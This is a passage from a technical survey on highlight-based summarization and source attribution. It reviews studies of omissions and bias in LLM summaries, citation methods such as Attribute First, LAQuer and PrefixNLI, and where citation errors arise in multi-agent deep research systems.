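| Average | 41.9 | 45.7 | 51.4 |

GenCS raised the average by almost four points, but on debate evidence and on finding the most important passages, Llama did better without GenCS training when its prompt contained two worked examples. Training for the specific task made a much larger difference. On medical claims, Llama reached 74.4 after training on that task's examples and 81.1 when GenCS was added, well above GPT-4.

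All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. GPT-4 did worst at finding the most important passages, which is what SummHelper's suggestions are meant to do. This may be partly because the reference for each set of articles comes from a single professional summary. Another professional might have chosen different passages, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable choices.

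Models also tended to stop selecting too early when given several long documents. When the researchers gave nine models one document at a time and joined the results, scores for finding all sentences on an aspect rose by an average of 22 points, but scores for finding support for a single statement fell by almost three, perhaps because there was much less to find.

### Poor and one-sided selections

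A CTR model cannot correct a bad selection, because its task is to convey only the highlights. Suppose someone highlights the vote to close the Mill Street bridge and the cost and duration of the repairs, but not the cracks. The model might write, "Lowmere council voted to close the Mill Street bridge. Repairs will cost £2.3 million and take nine months." Highlight faithfulness, coverage and source faithfulness are all 100%, yet the summary omits the reason for the closure. Readers can't detect this from the summary alone; they would have to look at the highlighted article and see that the sentence about the cracks is unmarked.

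Even word-for-word selections can mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to examine 1,600 summaries that 16 programs had made by copying parts of news articles, and 30.3% were found to have problems. Most of the problems were pronouns or linking words that had lost their context, which a CTR model can repair by rewriting. But 4.9% of the summaries misled readers without any such fault, for example by suggesting that the wrong people had won a steak-eating contest. The source may support every sentence in these summaries, but the choice of sentences makes them misleading.

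Omissions are also common in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. The comments were mostly positive, but the physicians reported missing information more often than invented information. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, give the counts as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

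A program can check a summary's claims against the source, but finding omissions also requires a way to decide what the summary should have contained. Lin and colleagues used doctors' past decisions, training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include in a summary. Their program lists the highest-ranked sentences that an AI summary fails to cover, though it will overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out. In a review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance.

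*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a particular fact. It changes the fact in the source, say from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably omits the fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method ranked them correctly 76–83% of the time, depending on the model, against 64% for the best alternative. After a correction for the effect of rewording alone, this fell to 59–62%. The user must specify which fact to test, so the method cannot detect that an important fact was overlooked.

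Models tend to leave out the same kinds of information each time, so a second summary may not make up for what the first omits. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of different lengths and recorded which information survived in the shortest ones. Each model was highly consistent from one run to the next, but its choices correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of importance (at most 0.35 for any model, averaged over four kinds of text). The experts often disagreed among themselves, but the correlation was weak even in fields where they agreed more. A model's answers about what was important were also a poor guide to what it would include.

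Some of these preferences concern position. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries on average resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or the end. Only 4–8% of summaries clearly resembled the beginning more than the middle.

It can be much larger in a long debate. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates and measured how much of each speech could be recovered from the summary. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, entirely left out many speakers from the middle of the debates. The Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. The Claude models also covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than others. This difference came mainly from omissions rather than false statements,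 so checking each summary sentence against the debate would not reveal it. The analysis controlled for speaking order but not for the content of the speeches, so some of the gap could arise because certain speeches are easier to condense.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias towards certain positions. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results by theme reduced it in all five models. Once Phi-4's summaries covered the middle of the debates, they too favoured left-of-centre parties.

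## From marked passages to citations a reader can check

When a model writes a summary from marked passages, those passages are a record of where the content came from. In their 2024 paper on FiC, Slobodkin and colleagues suggested using this record for *attribution*, which means linking a piece of generated text to the source passage that supports it. The group's later work follows an argument in three steps:

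1. If a system chooses the passages before it writes, they can serve as citations for the text.
2. Because the passages are short, a reader can check the text against them quickly.
3. Controlling what goes into a summary therefore also makes the summary easier to verify.

Slobodkin and colleagues warn that an FiC model may include content that nobody highlighted, which would make the citations incomplete or wrong. Even the best CTR model of 2023 took about one fact in seven from outside the highlights.

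Verification here also means checking only that the source supports a claim, not that the claim is true. Suppose the newspaper reported the cost of repairing the Mill Street bridge as £2.3 million when the true figure was £3.2 million. A summary that gives £2.3 million and cites the article is fully supported but false. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) count a claim as supported if one could truthfully say "According to" the source, followed by the claim. They left the reliability of sources to future work, and the Bar-Ilan group's experiments likewise compare texts only with their sources.

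### Attribute First, then Generate

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system on this argument in *Attribute First, then Generate*. It takes several documents and writes a summary or a long answer to a question.

In the system's first stage, content selection, a language model copies out the most important passages for a summary, or the ones that answer the question. The program searches the documents for each passage and discards any it cannot find. In the next stage, sentence planning, the model sorts the passages into ordered groups, each with enough material for one sentence.

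The model then writes the text one sentence at a time. For each sentence it receives the documents with the current group of passages highlighted, along with everything it has written so far. In symbols, it looks for the sentence sᵢ₊₁ that maximizes

> p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁…sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

where Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of passages. This is FiC on the scale of a single sentence, and the group of passages becomes the sentence's citation.

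In the Lowmere article, the plan might group the highlight about the council's vote with the one about the cracks. The model could then write, "Lowmere council voted to close the Mill Street bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." The two highlights support nearly all of this sentence, but not the word "after", because the dates are in unmarked text. A strict judge would call the citation incomplete.

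The researchers tried both small models trained for each stage and Gemini prompted with instructions and examples. For the human evaluation, they chose a version in which Gemini plans and writes in a single response. They compared it with ALCE, a 2023 method in which the model adds bracketed numbers as it writes, each citing a whole document.

| | Summaries: ALCE | Summaries: Attribute First | Answers: ALCE | Answers: Attribute First |
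|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited text per sentence, in tokens | 844 | 75 | 2,153 | 48 |
| Sentences with full support, according to human judges | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Time to check | 47 s | 22 s | 59 s | 35 s |
| Fluency, from 1 to 5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Citations became 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers, and checking time fell by 53% and 41%, respectively. Accuracy improved for answers but fell by nine points for summaries, although ALCE has an advantage in this test because a detail anywhere in the cited document counts as support.

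The judges considered 109 sentences unsupported, but about 42% of these had partial support. The missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one, so a reader can usually find them nearby. The model had evidently used text around the highlights, as earlier CTR models did. Even if the reader spent another 47 seconds on every unsupported summary sentence, the average time would be about 31 seconds, still well below ALCE's 47.

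A short citation is useful only if it contains the evidence. The small trained models produced the shortest citations, at 33 tokens for summaries and 21 for answers, but when checked with an NLI model, these citations fully supported only 64% of summary sentences and 53% of answer sentences.

### How short should a citation be?

Worledge and colleagues provide independent evidence for choosing passages first. They had GPT-4 answer 480 questions almost entirely in quotations, then reword the answers to varying degrees. In every version, 95–100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. Two systems that could add citations after writing did much worse. Citations covered every claim in only 43.4% of one system's sentences and 15.0% of the other's, which was Google's Gemini as of late 2024.

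But the study also shows that checking time depends on more than length. Paraphrasing the quotations raised it by over 40%, although the sources were the same. A reader can check a quotation by finding the same words in the source, but has to judge whether a paraphrase means the same thing. Participants still found the condensed answers more useful than the quotations. A summary has to condense and reword its source, so some of the checking time is unavoidable.

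In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether citations should be as short as possible. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four models to cite blocks while answering questions. They compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text. The smallest available blocks never gave the best citations, and blocks of four to eight sentences did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in all, its citation F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with blocks of eight. The correctness of the answers barely changed.

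The scoring exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a block counts as relevant if any sentence in it is. Wang and colleagues tested models that cite as they write, so their results don't directly apply to a system that selects first. Still, Slobodkin and colleagues saw something similar, as their support score rose when they extended citations from phrases to full sentences. Nobody has yet measured how block size affects a reader's checking time. When Wang and colleagues checked citations themselves, their impression was that they often had to read beyond blocks of one or two sentences, and that with blocks of 16 or more they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

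*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of GPT-3.5 summary intended for intelligence analysts. One summarized the whole source, and the other paraphrased sentences that a separate program had already selected. For each summary sentence, a program proposed three supporting sentences, and analysts judged them. The analysts found full support more often for the paraphrases on news, cyber-threat reports and disaster updates. On news, they found contradictions in 5.6% of cases, against 13.3% for the ordinary summaries. The researchers used only 30 sentences of each kind per dataset. The test also favoured the paraphrases, because their evidence came from a selection of about five sentences and the three proposed sentences covered most of it.

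### Letting the reader ask about one fact

A citation for a whole sentence can still cover more than a reader needs to check. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, found an average of 2.6 facts per sentence in the texts they studied. Their system lets the reader select the words in doubt and finds the source passages for those words alone.

The program first rewrites the selection as a statement that makes sense by itself. In "They deserve to know what they are eating", for example, it replaces "They" with "consumers", which appears in the previous sentence. It then searches for evidence in one of two ways:

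- *Prompting*: A language model receives the statement and the sources and returns the supporting passages. If its copy of a passage is inexact, the program looks for the closest match and, if necessary, asks again.
- *Internal representations*: A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that depends on the context. The program finds the source words whose numbers are most similar to those of the selected words. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't provide.

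Earlier researchers reported that the internal method beat prompting GPT-4, but they tested it only for citing paragraphs. To simulate readers, Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-4o to split summaries and answers into facts, then sampled ten from each text. An NLI model judged whether the passages supported each rewritten fact. The table gives lengths in content words.

| Text to check | Prompting: support | Prompting: length | Internal method: support | Internal method: length |
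|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 49.7% | 32 | 13.1% | 28 |
| Attribute First summary | 42.4% | 15 | 13.2% | 12 |
| Ordinary answer | 65.4% | 38 | 18.0% | 25 |
| Attribute First answer | 69.6% | 17 | 37.8% | 14 |

Prompting was far better throughout, though the researchers had to rebuild the internal method themselves because its inventors had not released any code.

Even prompting often returned incomplete evidence. For ordinary summaries, the full source documents supported 84.5% of the facts, but the short passages supported only about half. Much of the loss came from missing context. In one case, the program found the "issues" raised at a hearing about the Supreme Court, but no passage that mentioned the court. When the NLI model judged facts in their original wording, with pronouns and other gaps left in, support for ordinary summaries rose to 62.5%. In a small manual check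 of rewritten facts, the authors found support for 39.0% in ordinary summaries and 59.5% in ordinary answers. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a claim is false.

Citing marked passages instead of whole sentences could considerably reduce how much text a reader has to check. In a dataset where people marked the evidence by hand, the passages behind a single fact averaged 128 characters, compared with 231 for a whole sentence. But the study did not measure checking time or involve real readers, who might select different words.

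### Passages the model actually used

A citation can support a sentence even if the model never used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Germany from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct and helps a reader check the claim, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the sentence or that the model would follow a document that contradicted its memory.

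Training models to find correct answers doesn't seem to solve this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Across four datasets, such after-the-fact citations didn't fall by a statistically significant amount in any of the twelve comparisons, and they rose by three percentage points in one.

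Choosing passages first makes it more likely that they shaped the text, but the writing model can still use its memory or the rest of the document. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) restricts the writing process further. A language model first writes a short program that names source sentences and specifies how to paraphrase, compress or fuse them. Separate model calls then carry out these operations on the named sentences, which automatically become the citations.

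With GPT-4o, this raised citation F1 from 55.2 to 90.0 on news summaries and from 54.0 to 82.8 on long answers, compared with ALCE citing individual sentences. However, the answers became less similar to the reference answers, with ROUGE-L falling from 39.9 to 32.3. According to an NLI model, about 5% and 14% of the individual operations on the two question-answering datasets also produced text that their inputs did not support.

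### Checking while the model writes

A system can let the model write freely and intervene when it starts to go wrong, instead of choosing the content in advance. The look-ahead method used for CTR does this, but it is slow, and it can reject a good word because of an error that appears only later in the trial summary. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by testing the unfinished text itself.

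This requires a new definition of entailment, since half a sentence may not state anything. They count an unfinished text as entailed if the source entails some sensible completion of it. "Lowmere council voted to close the" passes because the source supports the ending "Mill Street bridge". The text is no longer entailed if the next words are "Quay Road bridge".

To train a checker, the researchers located the first unsupported phrase in each of many faulty summaries. Any beginning of the summary that stopped before this phrase was an example of supported text, and any that included the whole phrase was an example of unsupported text. The resulting model has one billion parameters. While another model writes, it estimates the probability p that the source entails the text so far plus each candidate token. If p is below 0.5, the program changes the candidate's score ℓ as follows:

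> ℓ ← ℓ + λ · log(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is negative here, so it lowers the score, and λ controls by how much. At p = 0.4 the penalty is about 0.4λ, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.2λ. A word to which the writing model assigns a high probability can therefore still be chosen when the penalty is small.

The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that a separate NLI model classified as supported by the source. XSum, like CNN/DailyMail, is a collection of news articles.

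| Writing model | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| The same with the checker | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| The same with the checker | 87.0 | 90.8 |

Harary and colleagues' main claim is that the smaller model with the checker matches the larger one in faithfulness and speed while using half the memory. The faithfulness claim is true for XSum, but on CNN/DailyMail the smaller model remains two points behind. The speed gain over look-ahead is clearer. With a one-billion-parameter writing model, an XSum summary took 4.8 seconds with the checker and 114 seconds with look-ahead.

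The PrefixNLI checker is weakest at the start of a sentence, where its F1 for detecting errors was 27.0. It also compares the text with the whole source, so it would allow the construction date of the Mill Street bridge even if the user had not highlighted that date. It can make a summary more faithful, but it produces no citations, so a reader who wants to confirm a claim still has to find the evidence.

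### Citations in deep research reports

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), more than 94% of the strongest models' links worked, and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model.

Several language-model agents usually work on such a report. Searchers collect material, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final text, so a fact or its citation can get lost at any handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find where this happens. They check each agent's output against the material it received, assuming for the test that this material is correct.

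Suppose an agent receives this note: "Repairs will cost £2.3 million [1]. Engineers found cracks in two supports [2]. The bridge dates from 1931." It could make four types of error:

- *Hallucination*: The agent writes that repairs will cost £5 million, which the note does not support.
- *Uncited input reliance*: It repeats that the bridge dates from 1931, though the note gives no source for this.
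- *Uncited output*: It gives the £2.3 million figure and leaves out the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: It mentions both the cost and the cracks but cites only [1].

The researchers applied the test to three leading open-source systems, using 20 research questions. When a sentence in the final report lacked adequate citations, they tested the orchestrator first. If it had handled its input correctly, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the information, and so on towards the original web page. GPT-5 mini made the individual judgments, which matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

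In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, citations adequately supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and most of the others were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a single small model, it introduced all of them, and 95% were hallucinations, often precise statistics that the cited source did not contain.

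AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agents. Tracing can still attribute more of the report's errors to the orchestrator, partly because much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. Tracing also starts from the end and stops at the first agent found at fault, so if the orchestrator mishandles a sentence that was already wrong, only the orchestrator's error counts.

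The most reliable components generally worked from one document at a time. For example, AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in only 3.8% of the snippets it copied from web pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator these snippets instead of the researchers' notes. This brings AI-Q closer to Attribute First, since the final writer works from short passages of the original sources. In a separate trial, they kept the notes and instructed the orchestrator to "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

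On 50 questions, either change raised citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had an adequate one, from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. The share of citations that were relevant rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The overall quality of the reports stayed about the same.
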